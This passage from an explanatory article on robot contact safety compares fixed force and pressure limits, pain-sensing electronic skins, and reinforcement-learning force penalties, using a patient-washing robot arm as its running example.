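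Padding reduces the force of a collision without needing time to react. If a layer with a stiffness of 10 N per millimetre (an invented figure) covers the robot, the padding and the hand together have a stiffness of 8.8 N per millimetre, and a delay of 10 milliseconds adds only 22 N. The padding stops helping once it is fully compressed. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) reports 2,250 collision measurements on three robots, which separated the effect of the padding from that of the sensor inside it. The researchers added the padding's stiffness and thickness to the ISO/TS 15066 model, which then predicted impact forces more accurately, but they still consider measurements on the actual installation indispensable.

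Reacting after contact works much better in slow, soft tasks. Suppose the washing arm presses towards a forearm at 0.05 m/s, the tissue has a stiffness of 5 N per millimetre, and the robot starts to react at 20 N. The force rises by 0.25 N per millisecond, so the robot has 60 milliseconds before the force reaches 35 N. Even the slowest detection in the parallel-robot tests would have been just fast enough.

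### A line of code or a safety function

A programmer can enforce a 35 N limit with one line of code that stops the arm when the force sensor reads above 35 N. This will probably work on most days. But the program can hang, a loose cable can leave the sensor reading stuck at 12 N, or a colleague tired of unnecessary stops can raise the limit to 60 N.

A safety function is a part of the control system whose failure would raise the risk to people, so its manufacturer has to show how reliable it is. A common design uses two channels that measure and calculate separately. If their results disagree or either channel sends no signal, the robot stops. The safety settings are separate from the application program, which can make the robot press less hard than the limit allows but can't raise the limit.

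The same skin can trigger either the usual industrial stop or graded reflexes. To get graded reflexes, Babayeva and colleagues read the pressures through a special maintenance controller and processed them in the Robot Operating System, open-source software popular in research. This gave them much more control over the reaction, but it also meant the reflex ran as ordinary software, which would need to be backed up by a safety function in a workplace.

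A sensible design for the washing arm would use both. The application program would keep the cloth at a comfortable pressure and ease off near 35 N, while a safety function would limit the arm's speed and stop it if the program failed.

### The artificial robot nervous system

In people, the reflex that pulls a hand away from something hot is more complicated than a switch with a set temperature. It depends on how excitable the nerve circuit in the spinal cord is, on signals from the brain and on how the stimulus changes over time (Wang, Guadarrama Olvera and Cheng, 2025). A stronger stimulus also causes a stronger reflex.

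Kuehn and Haddadin built some of this into the controller, using the four classes of pain described earlier. Their artificial robot nervous system simulates a layer of tissue 20 mm thick that covers the robot and contains about ten artificial neurons per cubic centimetre. As an object sinks in, it activates more of them, and each one fires, pauses briefly and fires again for as long as the contact lasts. The software derives signals for the depth and speed of the contact, the stress in the tissue and the number of repeated impacts.

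These signals modify the impedance control introduced in the first section. Stress moves the commanded position $x_d$ away from the contact, so the arm retreats. Repeated impacts raise the stiffness $K$, and a deep or fast impact adds an extra push away from the object. Moderate pain produces the same changes as light pain, but with larger gains and a slower recovery. After a painful contact, the arm returns to the "no pain" class only once it has fully recovered.

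Stiffening the arm is questionable near people. It helps the arm retreat faster from the next blow, but a stiffer arm also pushes harder on anything behind it. In the simulation, stiffness increased by at most 10 percent, so the effect there would be small. The controller also depends on knowing the direction of contact, so a wrong estimate could send the arm the wrong way.

For the test on a real arm, Kuehn and Haddadin replaced the imaginary tissue with the touch sensor at the tip and added a reaction to heat. When the sensor touched a cup of boiling water, the arm turned every joint by five degrees and waited four seconds before returning, values they found by trial. The controller does not learn, although the paper's title uses the word "teach". Engineers set its thresholds, gains and recovery rates, and the same contact under the same conditions produces the same reaction. IEEE Spectrum's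 *Researchers Teaching Robots to Feel and React to Pain* called the work a first step towards a pain-based reflex controller.

### Reflexes inside the skin

Some researchers have moved the reflex out of the central computer and into the skin. This reduces the data that has to travel through the robot and shortens the delay before it reacts.

The University of Glasgow's *E-skin that can feel pain could create new generation of touch-sensitive robots* (2022) describes a robot hand with a pressure sensor on its palm and a printed grid of 168 synaptic transistors, which imitate the connections between nerve cells. The circuit converts pressure into voltage spikes whose frequency varies with the pressure. The hand recoiled when someone jabbed its palm.

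By the university's account, the hand recoiled when the input voltage passed a threshold that the team had set. That is a fixed limit, whatever the components are made of, although the university says that the hand "learned" to move away. The transistors may well be capable of what Ravinder Dahiya, who led the group, calls "distributed learning at the hardware level".

The skin from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore can more plausibly be said to learn. *Self healable neuromorphic memtransistor elements for decentralized sensory signal processing in robotics* describes a skin made of memtransistors, which are transistors whose response depends on the signals they have received before. Some of them serve as artificial nociceptors. The researchers used 1-volt pulses to represent ordinary touch and set the pain threshold at an output current of 3.3 milliamperes. In the normal state,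 about 50 pulses in a row did not raise the current to that threshold.

The researchers then simulated an injury with a shock of 2.25 volts for three seconds. Afterwards, the same 1-volt pulses crossed the pain threshold within 20 pulses. A shock of 2.5 volts made the response even stronger. The threshold stayed at 3.3 milliamperes throughout, while the device's response to the same pulses grew. The effect faded over the following minutes, and the researchers could also reduce it with a pulse of opposite polarity. An arm with this skin would react more easily to contact for a while after a bad knock, as a person does with a bruise.

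Other memtransistors in the skin store lasting changes and link patterns of touch to pain. The team trained four of them on five patterns that represented pencil tips of different sharpness, and paired only the sharpest with a pain signal. After three repetitions, that pattern alone produced a strong response, even with no signal from the nociceptors. If a nociceptor fails before the training, the skin never forms the link. The material also repairs itself to some extent, and 19 of 20 samples worked again 24 hours after a knife cut.

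*Memristor-based artificial sensory nervous system for efficient neuro-inspired robotics* describes a robot arm that gradually stopped reacting to repeated harmless touches but kept reacting to electric shocks, which represented pain. The component that stores this learned behavior retains it even when the power fails.

*Self-reconfigurable Multifunctional Memristive Nociceptor for Intelligent Robotics* argues for such flexibility on the grounds that nociceptors with a fixed response may misjudge hazards when conditions change. But a robot arm that gets used to being touched is awkward to approve, because it may react differently a few days after it was tested, and restarting it won't restore the original behaviour. Contact that is harmless to the arm may also still harm the patient.

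### The City University of Hong Kong skin

A more recent skin, described in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December 2025, goes back to a preset threshold. Its sensors feed a circuit that converts pressure into electrical pulses. According to TechSpot, stronger pressure mainly makes the pulses more frequent, while their shape, size and duration identify the sensor they came from. When the signal crosses the pain threshold, the skin triggers a movement without involving the central controller. In tests, a robot arm recoiled from excessive pressure.

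City University of Hong Kong's *Prof. YU Xinge's Research Team Develops Neuromorphic Robotic e-skin* (2025) says that the reflex responds to "intense or persistent pressure". A circuit that adds up pulses until they reach a set total would behave this way, since a hard jab would reach the total quickly and a moderate push would reach it more slowly. That would be useful against slow crushing, but it could also make the washing arm suddenly jerk away after resting its elbow on the mattress for a minute.

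Each sensor also sends a regular pulse to confirm that it is working, and if the pulses stop, the system marks that patch as damaged or disconnected. The patches attach magnetically, so a technician can replace a damaged one. Safety functions need self-monitoring like these pulses, because a dead sensor otherwise looks the same as one that nobody is touching. But monitoring the sensors isn't enough to make the reflex a safety function, since the circuit that triggers the movement could also fail.

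New Atlas' *What happens if robots learn to feel physical harm?*, which mistakenly credits the Technical University of Munich, reports that the skin responds within milliseconds but covers only limited areas. The speed is an advantage. *Biomimetic Tactile Systems of Electronic Skin*, a doctoral thesis from the same Hong Kong group, gives a response time of 127 milliseconds for a different skin, during which a robot moving at 0.25 m/s would travel 32 mm. But a local reflex only shortens the delay before the arm reacts. It doesn't reduce the momentum the arm already has, which in the table example was enough on its own to exceed the limit.

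The designs divide fixed and adaptive parts in different ways:

| Design | What is fixed | What adapts | Whom it is meant to protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuehn and Haddadin | Pain classes, gains and recovery rates | The strength of the reaction during a contact | The robot; people may benefit indirectly |
| University of Glasgow | The voltage that triggers the recoil | Nothing in the recoil as described | The robot hand |
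| Nanyang skin | The current that counts as pain | Sensitivity after injury; links between touch and pain | The robot arm |
| City University of Hong Kong | The pain threshold | Nothing in the threshold | The robot, mainly |

### Whose pain the threshold describes

TechSpot reports that the Hong Kong researchers calibrated their threshold against pressures that humans typically find painful. The other thresholds were not set this way. The prosthetic sensor in *A Bioinspired Perceptual Sensor for Spatiotemporal Decoding of Haptic and Pain Stimuli*, for example, signals pain at 12.8 kilopascals, a threshold its designers chose from a change in the device's electrical behaviour. The lowest human pressure limit in the earlier comparison, 230 kilopascals for the jaw muscle, is about 18 times as high.

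When a robot's skin presses directly against a person, the pressure is the same on both sides of the contact. A skin calibrated to human pain could therefore give some warning that the person is being hurt, even though its makers intended it to protect the robot. The warning would be rough, because a single threshold can't suit both a fingertip and a jaw, and the skin has no information about which it is touching. Whalen writes in *The Debrief* that several contacts at once can also confuse the system, and a robot that lifts or washes someone will often touch them in several places.

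On the washing arm, such a skin would be most useful along the forearm and elbow, where the wrist sensor can't detect contact. It would not measure the pressure under the washcloth, because the cloth and the gripper come between the skin and the patient. The robot would still have to rely on the wrist sensor for that contact, and because the sensor measures only force, the contact area would remain uncertain.

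## Recognising when a fixed limit is not enough

The wrist sensor on the washing arm measures total force, so the engineer can limit only total force. That protects the patient as long as painful contacts always involve more force than the contacts that clean the skin, but in many tasks some painful contacts involve no more force than useful ones.

### The overlap argument

The case against relying on a single force limit has two premises and a conclusion:

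1. A force limit separates harmful contacts from useful ones only if every harmful contact exceeds it and every contact that the task needs stays below it.
2. In many contact-rich tasks, some harmful contacts involve less force than some of the contacts that the task needs.
3. Any force limit for such a task therefore permits some harm or blocks part of the task.

In symbols, the engineer is looking for a limit $L$ with

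$F_{\text{task}} < L < F_{\text{harm}}$

where $F_{\text{task}}$ is the largest force that the task needs and $F_{\text{harm}}$ is the smallest force that does harm. If $F_{\text{harm}}$ is smaller than $F_{\text{task}}$, no such limit exists. Lowering $L$ blocks more of the task and raising it permits more harm, so tuning only exchanges one error for the other.

The first premise is close to a definition and the conclusion follows from the two premises, so anyone who rejects the argument has to deny the overlap. Whether there is an overlap depends on the task. An arm that moves boxes past a worker doesn't need to press on the worker at all, so a very low limit suits it well. The argument also applies only to force, and contacts that overlap in force may differ clearly in another quantity, such as pressure.

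### Fifteen newtons on a forearm

Imagine that a metal clip holds the washcloth to the gripper. The arm presses with 15 N, and 20 cm² of cloth touches the patient's forearm. The pressure is

$\dfrac{15\ \text{N}}{20\ \text{cm}^2} = 0.75\ \text{N/cm}^2$

Then the cloth slips, and one corner of the clip takes the whole load. The corner has an area of 0.05 cm², a square a little over 2 mm wide, so the pressure is

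$\dfrac{15\ \text{N}}{0.05\ \text{cm}^2} = 300\ \text{N/cm}^2$

The force is 15 N both times, less than half of the arm's 35 N limit.

*Collaborative robot systems* (2017), published by the German accident insurers' association (DGUV), gives the official limits for clamping the forearm muscle as 160 N and 180 N/cm². The pressure under the cloth is less than half a percent of the pressure limit, while the pressure under the clip exceeds it by two thirds. The pressure limit doubles to 360 N/cm² for an impact, so a brief tap with the clip would be within it. The pressure under the clip is five times the 60 N/cm² that Behrens and Pliske found for clamping.

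An application fails under the DGUV guidance if it exceeds either the force or the pressure limit, so the clip would fail if anyone measured it. But while the robot is working, it monitors only force or torque. The guidance treats this as covering pressure too, given the shape of the surfaces involved. Once the cloth slips, that shape changes, but the robot still enforces a force limit meant for cloth.

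Lowering the limit might help. Pressure at the clip corner stays within 180 N/cm² if the force is at most 9 N, and within 60 N/cm² if it is at most 3 N. The average wiping force in the blue powder experiment was below 6 N, so a 9 N limit might allow a light wash, but a 3 N limit would interrupt it. Whether the forearm case is a true overlap therefore depends on how hard the dirt is to remove and which pain data the engineer trusts.

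### Sharp and blunt contact

In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asks whether a force-limited robot is still acceptable when it handles a knife. That can't be judged from force limits alone, because a knife cuts at forces that are harmless from a flat surface.

The force at which contact becomes painful depends on the shape of the robot's surface, even when the robot isn't holding anything sharp. The Korean impact trial *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* used a wedge with its edge rounded to a radius of 5 mm and a cylinder with a radius of 40 mm, both chosen to resemble the outer surfaces of ordinary industrial robots. At the deltoid muscle of the shoulder, the third quartile for pain onset was about 168 N with the wedge and 272 N with the cylinder.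 The gap was smaller on the thigh, at 255 N with the wedge and 311 N with the cylinder.

Based on the distributions the researchers fitted to their data, a 180 N impact to the shoulder would hurt more than three quarters of the men if it came from the wedge, but fewer than a quarter if it came from the cylinder. ISO/TS 15066 allows 300 N there, a force at which either shape would hurt more than three quarters of them. The researchers doubt that a single limit for each part of the body can keep people safe around robots of varied shapes.

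For sharper tools, researchers use animal tissue instead of volunteers. Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, point out that the thresholds in the standards assume a contact area of at least 1 cm², twenty times the area of the clip corner. They ran 351 drop tests on pig claws and 117 on chicken drumsticks as stand-ins for the human hand. The falling weights ended in a wedge, a pointed corner or the edge of a 1.5 mm sheet, and struck at 0.2 to 2 m/s. After each series the team examined the skin, then opened the samples to check for damage to muscle and bone.

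The tests link each shape to combinations of mass and speed that an engineer can look up for a similar tool. Pig and chicken skin are imperfect substitutes for human skin, and neither can be used to measure when a contact starts to hurt. Slaughterhouses treat pig skin with heat, which toughens it, while chicken skin is thinner than the skin on the back of a human hand, so tests on pig skin probably underestimate injury and tests on chicken skin overestimate it.

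Clamping makes sharp contact much worse. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) cites one study in which the ISO limits were too high to prevent skin damage from sharp, clamped contact, and another in which critical skin injuries occurred only at speeds 5 to 20 times higher when the body part was free to move than when it was clamped. A speed limit that protects a trapped finger may therefore be 5 to 20 times stricter than a free finger needs. A robot that can't tell whether a finger is trapped has to use the stricter limit in both cases.

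### Time, rubbing and the person

The clip corner at 300 N/cm² is within the official limit for half a second and over it afterwards, with no change in force. Repetition has a similar effect. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft technical report on contact between people and moving machine parts, sets different limits for contacts that may happen any number of times and contacts that may happen to the same person at most once a day:

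| Contact | Any number of times | At most once a day |
|---|---|---|
| Brief impact | 44 N and 56 N/cm² | 120 N and 150 N/cm² |
| Sustained pressing | 22 N and 28 N/cm² | 43 N and 54 N/cm² |

By these numbers, the washing arm could press with 35 N once a day but not on every stroke. That seems too strict for a large soft cloth. The force limits are roughly the pressure limits multiplied by 0.8 cm², the smallest contact area that the draft covers. Spread over 20 cm², 35 N is only 1.75 N/cm². ISO has sent the draft back to its committee, so the numbers may change.

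There is still little evidence on repeated contact. Veeva's *comfort thresholds for repetitive forces* lists a trial meant to include 15 healthy adults, some aged 18 to 35 and others 55 to 85, who can release the force whenever they want. Including older people fills one gap left by the earlier pain studies, but 15 people are too few to set a limit for everyone.

Washing also rubs the skin sideways. The draft limits shear stress (sideways force divided by area) to 5 N/cm² for a single slide and 2.5 N/cm² for rubbing that lasts longer than 30 minutes. If the cloth bunches up and presses with 15 N through only 2 cm², the pressure is 7.5 N/cm², well within the limits in the table. With an assumed friction coefficient of 0.5, the shear stress is 3.75 N/cm², which is acceptable for a single slide but too high for more than 30 minutes of rubbing. The same 15 N through the full 20 cm² of cloth would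 produce a tenth of the shear stress.

Sideways movement is not always more dangerous, however. *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (2026) reports 1,080 impact experiments on pig tissue that was free to move. Shearing impacts needed more energy to cause injury than perpendicular ones, perhaps because a glancing blow delivers less of its energy to the tissue. The experiments tested single impacts, so the results don't contradict a strict limit on prolonged rubbing, but they do mean that an engineer can't handle shear simply by lowering every limit.

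Location adds to the overlap, since a single wash passes over several points on the body, and average pain onset varied more than fourfold between points in the tests by Han and colleagues. Pain onset also varies between people. With the same wedge on the same muscle, one man in the impact trial felt pain at about 89 N and another only at 313 N, a larger difference than that between the average results for the two shapes. A patient with a fresh bruise or a healing fracture might not tolerate even 89 N.

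A force sensor in a robot's wrist can miss harmful contacts, such as the robot's elbow pressing against a person or its gripper pinching a fold of skin. In a pinch, the skin pushes the gripper's two fingers apart with equal and opposite forces. These cancel out at the wrist, so the sensor may read almost nothing however hard the pinch, and no setting of a wrist-force limit can prevent the injury.

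### How contact changes during a task

Robots in contact-rich tasks switch abruptly between free motion, impact, sticking and sliding. Zhang and colleagues explain that different equations govern each, so a mathematical proof of safety for one often stops holding when the robot switches to another. The washing arm's speed at contact largely determines the force of the impact, but after that the force depends mainly on the target position the controller sets for the hand.

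Sticking and sliding can alternate several times in one stroke. If the arm presses down at 15 N and the friction coefficients are assumed to be 0.6 for sticking and 0.4 for sliding, damp skin may grip the cloth until the sideways force reaches 9 N and then let it slide at 6 N. If the arm behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 500 N per metre, the commanded position is 18 mm ahead of the hand when the cloth breaks free. The hand then lurches forward by 6 to 12 mm, depending on the damping. The total force never exceeds about 17.5 N and drops during the lurch, so it doesn't trigger a 35 N limit, even if the hand is lurching towards a wound.

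A stiffer arm would lurch less but control its pressing force less well. Tracking a position conflicts with limiting a force whenever the robot misjudges where the surface is. The figures below assume that the arm should press with 15 N and misjudges the height of the forearm by 5 mm in either direction.

| Stiffness | Pressing force | Sideways lag at 9 N of friction |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 N/m | From no contact to 40 N | 1.8 mm |
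| 500 N/m | 12.5 N to 17.5 N | 18 mm |

The stiff arm follows its path closely but sometimes loses contact or exceeds 35 N, while the soft arm keeps its force steady but falls well behind its path. Engineers can reduce this trade-off by making the arm soft perpendicular to the skin and stiff along it. This requires knowing which way the skin faces, and that direction changes within a few centimetres around a wrist or an elbow.

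A high force can be a sign of success. A snap-fit connector, for example, resists until it clicks into place, so a robot that stops at the first sharp rise in force will never insert it.

### When stopping is the hazard

A force limit usually comes with a stop, on the assumption that a stationary robot is safe. Zanella and colleagues remark that a robot could trivially satisfy the safety standards by staying switched off. The assumption roughly holds for an arm bolted to a bench with nobody underneath it, but in other situations, cutting the power or freezing the arm causes harm.

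A robot arm that stops can keep a hand trapped, so DGUV requires a way for people to free themselves, such as a switch that releases the holding brakes. It also says that if designers can't prevent clamping entirely, it should happen only to a person's arms and hands. But releasing the brakes can let an unpowered robot arm sink under its own weight onto a hand underneath it. A patient with one arm pinned and little strength in the other may not be able to reach the switch or push the robot away.

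Lifting a person poses the opposite problem to the clip. A 70 kg person weighs about 690 N, more than three times the 210 N that ISO/TS 15066 allows for clamping the back. Spread over 1,000 cm² of padded support, that weight produces a pressure of only 0.7 N/cm², slightly less than the washcloth does. An ordinary force limit would prevent a robot from lifting patients, and a robot that stopped halfway would leave the patient hanging between the bed and the chair. The safe response may be to continue to the chair or to lower the patient slowly, both of which require the robot to keep applying a large force. The ISO draft treats lifting separately from other contacts. It also excludes injuries that follow the first contact, such as those from a fall, so an engineer would have to assess the risk of dropping a patient by other means.

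Two-legged robots need power to stay upright. Some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kg), and the safety engineer Michele Silva told the *Wall Street Journal* (in an article republished by Mint) that one that loses power "can fall over and crush you". Neura Robotics says its 80 kg humanoid tries to regain its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapses onto itself instead of toppling. Dexmate avoids the problem by mounting its robot on a heavy wheeled base. Humanoid makers told the *Journal* they knew of no serious injuries so far, although few of these robots work close to people yet. An ISO committee is writing a standard on the loss of stability.

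False alarms are more serious for robots that lift people. An unnecessary stop delays a factory arm by a few seconds, but it could make a person fall in mid-lift. A designer who lowers the stopping threshold to protect a patient's skin may therefore increase the risk of broken bones from a fall.

### The case for better fixed limits

Advocates of fixed limits can reply that the overlap argument rules out only a single limit, and ISO/TS 15066 already sets many. Engineers can also set limits for each tool and each phase of a task. For example, they might limit the washing arm to 5 N while it searches for the forearm and 35 N while it scrubs. Zhang and colleagues describe limits on force, on how fast it rises, and on impulse, which is force added up over time.

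A designer can make the clip safe even more simply, by rounding its corner and covering it with silicone so that the clip touches the skin over at least 1 cm². At 15 N the pressure is then at most 15 N/cm², a quarter of the strict Fraunhofer limit, and the overlap is gone. This protects better than any learned model could, because it doesn't depend on a camera or software and works even when the computer has crashed.

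Reducing the moving mass helps in the same way. *Safe & Accurate at Speed with Tendons* (2023) describes a tendon-driven arm that produced contact forces similar to those of two common research and industrial arms while moving almost four times as fast. In the two-mass model from the earlier section, this would correspond to a reduced mass about one-sixteenth that of the other arms. According to the paper, the arm could still cause serious injuries at full speed.

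A robot can also reduce its effective mass by choosing its posture. For a test with a screwdriver, Kirschner and colleagues found a posture that gave their robot arm an effective mass of 1.5 kg at the tip. All else being equal, the permitted speed for a body part that can't recoil is nearly three times as high at 1.5 kg as at the 12 kg in the earlier worked example.

Workplace layout can remove other cases. *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (Kirschner, Yang and Elshani, 2024) notes that clamping can happen only in certain parts of a workspace and that designers can arrange the work to avoid it. The remaining risk is accidental collision in open space, which is hard to eliminate without slowing the robot.

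Together these measures answer most of the causes of overlap, at least in part:

| Cause of overlap | Fixed remedy | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Small or sharp contact | Rounded, padded tools; a pressure limit for each tool | A ring, or a drip needle taped to the patient's arm |
| Clamping | Room to recoil; lower speed where there is none | A person who is lying or leaning on something |
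| Long or repeated contact | A timer that lowers the limit | Skin that was already sore |
| Body region | A separate limit for each region | Mistakes about which region the robot is touching |
| The person's condition | A limit set by a carer | Changes since the carer set it |
| Contact away from the sensor | Sensitive skin or joint sensors | Pinches and uncovered patches |

The last column may hardly matter for a factory cell with one tool, a flat workpiece and healthy adults. DGUV accepts that the method doesn't cover some jobs, and advises against using it with large, heavy or angular workpieces. Care work is harder, because the drip needle is on the patient's side of the cloth. Padding the robot doesn't remove the needle, and the robot may not detect it.

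The more limits there are, the more information the robot needs to choose among them. A limit of 10 N for the wrist bone does not protect the wrist if the robot misidentifies it as the upper arm while washing someone. The number of settings also multiplies with each distinction, so separate values for 29 points on the body, two kinds of contact, five tools and four task phases would require 1,160 settings. Many would be identical, but someone has to justify each one, and DGUV calls for new measurements after changes to the program or the parts. Kirschner and colleagues say that repeating such measurements can stop a production line for long periods.

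Fixed limits also work less well for contact that people want. Fraunhofer IFF's *Biomechanical Thresholds from Other Applications (KAN Study)* calls for risk assessments to distinguish desired contact from collisions, while keeping the load tolerable in both. A firm massage may hurt slightly and still be what the person asked for, but the same pressure from a robot reaching for a towel would be a fault.

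These gaps are a reason to consider learned sensitivity, but learning alone doesn't remove the overlap. If the only input is the force at the wrist, and the cloth and the clip both produce a steady 15 N, a neural network can't distinguish them any better than a fixed limit can. It needs another signal that differs between the two, such as a camera image, the vibration of metal scraping on skin, or the change in force when the cloth slipped. A simple rule based on such a signal may work well enough.

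### Signs of an inadequate limit

Frequent false stops are usually the earliest sign, but a noisy sensor can also cause them. Noise stops the arm at random, including when it is moving through empty air, and a better sensor or filter will fix that. If the stops cluster when the arm has to scrub hard, the task probably needs more force than the limit allows. An engineer could check this by adapting a test from Rustler and colleagues, in which a robot performed a mock pick-and-place task at different collision thresholds while bumping into movable buckets and a force gauge fixed to a table. Running the washing task this way would show how much work each threshold prevents and how much force it allows.

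Another sign is that someone has raised the limit to finish the job. In the experiment with blue powder, the researchers raised their threshold to 20 N because a large cloth spread the load, which is a sound reason as long as the cloth stays in place. If the only reason given in the maintenance log is that the robot kept stopping, nobody has shown that the higher limit is safe, and an engineer should check it against the pain data before the robot touches anyone again.

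Harm below the limit is the clearest evidence that the limit is not enough. If a patient is cut on the forearm during a wash and the recorded force never exceeded 15 N, the 35 N limit did not protect against that kind of contact, however many earlier washes went well. The force record has to come from a sensor that could have measured the contact, because some sensors may not register a pinch or a pressing elbow. Complaints and red marks are also evidence, especially when they recur in the same place or with the same tool.

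An engineer needs records of a robot's contacts to tell whether a fixed limit is enough. In *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, Pei (2026) argues that completing a task isn't enough to show that a robot handled the contact correctly, and recommends recording force, damage and human interventions alongside the outcome. From these records, the engineer can list the contacts that did harm and those the task needed, then compare the lowest force in the first list with the highest in the second. If the two ranges of force overlap, the engineer should look first for a hardware change that separates them, then for a more specific limit. A learned model is worth the extra work if neither is enough and the robot has a signal that distinguishes the two kinds of contact.

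## Training a robot to hold back

A robot can learn to press less hard through reinforcement learning, but Zhang and colleagues warn that a robot exploring by trial and error may injure people nearby or damage itself or its surroundings. Researchers therefore usually train the policy in simulation, where it can jam a peg thousands of times without breaking anything, and then run the finished policy on a real arm. Much of this work concerns assembly, where harm means a dropped nut or a damaged connector. The same mathematics would apply to the washing arm, which presses on a forearm instead of a connector.

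### A penalty for excess force

In *FORGE* (2024), Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues trained a robot arm to fit parts together. Their reward subtracts points whenever the arm presses too hard:

$R = -\beta \max(0,\ \|F\| - F_{th})$

Here $\|F\|$ is the size of the contact force, $F_{th}$ is the threshold, and $\beta$ is the number of points that each newton above the threshold costs. They set $\beta$ to 0.2 for inserting a peg and 0.05 for fitting gears and nuts. With a threshold of 7.5 N, three forces give these penalties:

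| Contact force | Excess | Penalty for a peg | Penalty for a gear or nut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 N | None | 0 | 0 |
| 10 N | 2.5 N | −0.5 | −0.125 |
| 20 N | 12.5 N | −2.5 | −0.625 |

The policy chooses a new movement 15 times a second and receives the penalty each time, so it loses 7.5 points for pressing a peg at 10 N for one second.

Below the threshold, the penalty gives the policy no reason to prefer 3 N to 7 N, and above it each extra newton adds the same amount. *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (He and Deng, 2026) includes a force penalty that instead starts at 90 percent of the limit and grows with the square of the excess over that point. For a limit of 7.5 N, the penalty is 0.11 points at 7 N, 1 point at the limit and 9 points at 9 N. This discourages the policy from getting close to the limit and penalizes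 large overshoots heavily.

During training, the algorithm makes a movement more likely if it earned more reward than expected and less likely if it earned less. If one way of starting a nut takes 6 N and another takes 12 N, the gentler way earns more and gradually becomes more common. In FORGE, the policy receives noisy force readings, as it would on a real robot, but the simulator calculates the penalty from the exact force.

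### A multiplier that adjusts itself

With a penalty, engineers have to guess how many points a newton should cost. Constrained reinforcement learning adjusts the cost during training. The engineers set a bound $d$ on the average cost per attempt, and the algorithm looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$

where $J_R$ is the average reward, $J_C$ is the average cost, and $\lambda$ is a multiplier. After each round of training, the algorithm updates the multiplier with a step size $\alpha$:

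$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C - d)\big)$

The multiplier rises while the average cost is above the bound and falls while the cost is below it. An ordinary penalty is like a multiplier that never changes.

In the first section, the washing arm gained three points by pressing at 40 N instead of 35 N, and a penalty of 0.2 points per newton was too small to stop it. Suppose the engineers now allow an average excess of 1 N per stroke and set the step size to 0.04. If every stroke is at 40 N, the average excess is 5 N, which is 4 N over the allowance, so the multiplier rises by 0.16 per round, from 0.2 to 0.36, 0.52 and 0.68. The penalty for the harder stroke is then 3.4 points, more than the three points it gains.

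But the bound limits only the average excess. A policy that presses at 40 N on one stroke in five and at 35 N on the others has an average excess of 1 N, so it meets the bound even though the patient still gets strokes above the limit. A bound of zero would rule this out in principle, but training usually approaches such a bound without quite reaching it.

*Manifold Generative Annealing for Contact Constraint-aware Impedance Control with Reinforcement Learning Prior* (2026) also describes the usual constrained methods as limiting the expected total cost. *MDPO* (2026), a paper on robot hands, distinguishes limits on a total from limits that apply at every moment. Relaxing the limit on the total may help the robot finish the task but also make it more likely to exceed a limit that applies at every moment. Giving each requirement its own multiplier adds settings to tune, and training may become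 unstable or produce an overly cautious policy.

Contact makes a constraint hard to model precisely because it involves brief force spikes, uncertain friction and sudden changes in the dynamics, according to *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* (2025). *ContactRL* (2025) reports a test in which a simulated robot made contact with a person's hand, placed differently in each of 1,000 runs. The paper's own method completed the task in 87.2 percent of runs, compared with 55.6 percent for a method with an adjustable multiplier and 33.3 percent for another established constrained method. These figures measure task success, not how gently each method pressed. The comparison may also favor the paper's own method, because researchers often tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with.

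The three systems described next all discourage excess force with penalties of fixed size, including the one with "constraint" in its name.

### FORGE: the limit as an input

The arm in FORGE has to fit parts together even when its estimate of their position is wrong by up to 5 mm. It can't aim accurately enough to avoid unwanted contact, so it has to search by touch. It inserts an 8 mm peg into a socket with 0.5 mm of clearance, slides a gear onto a shaft so that its teeth mesh with the neighbouring gears, and starts a nut on a 16 mm bolt.

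The policy receives the force threshold as an input, along with the estimated force and the position and speed of the hand. During training, the threshold varies between 5 N and 10 N, so a single policy learns to move under any threshold in that range. An engineer can then change the threshold on the real robot without retraining the policy.

Simulated friction never quite matches real friction, so Noseworthy and colleagues varied it widely in training. They also varied the controller's stiffness between 400 and 800 N per metre and the maximum distance between the hand and its target between 1.6 and 2.5 cm. The product of the two is the largest force the controller can command, which ranged from 6.4 N to 20 N. The policy doesn't receive the stiffness as an input, so it has to adjust its movements to the measured force. With a stiff controller, it learns to make smaller movements.

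The policies ran on a real Franka Panda arm, with 45 attempts for each result. The table gives the success rate and the average peak force, and shows the effect of leaving out each component.

| Version | Peg | Gear | Nut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete FORGE | 84%, 12.8 N | 98%, 15.1 N | 69%, 14.5 N |
| No force readings | 82%, 14.2 N | 93%, 14.7 N | 40%, 15.0 N |
| No variation in friction, stiffness and other dynamics | 91%, 13.1 N | 87%, 13.9 N | 56%, 14.1 N |
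| No force penalty, medium stiffness | 71%, 16.6 N | 73%, 15.7 N | Nut always slipped from the gripper |
| No force penalty, low stiffness | 64%, 11.9 N | 82%, 11.0 N | Nut always slipped from the gripper |
| None of these components | 64%, 17.9 N | 69%, 18.3 N | 40%, 17.3 N |
| IndustReal, an earlier method | 82%, 21.2 N | 87%, 20.5 N | 36%, 22.3 N |

The complete system ran at medium stiffness, so the fairest test of the penalty is a comparison with the version that lacked it at the same stiffness. The penalty raised the success rate by 13 percentage points for the peg and 25 for the gear. With so few attempts, the peg result could be partly luck, but the gear result is fairly clear. A softer controller without the penalty pressed even more gently than complete FORGE but failed more often. Lowering the stiffness weakens every push, including the useful ones, whereas a trained policy can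 vary how hard it pushes.

Force readings mattered most for the nut, which slips easily. Varying the dynamics had no consistent effect on success in these tests, but it helped when the researchers changed the stiffness of the real controller. With a threshold of 7.5 N, the complete version of FORGE kept its average force low at all five stiffness settings. The version without force readings often exceeded the threshold at the higher settings.

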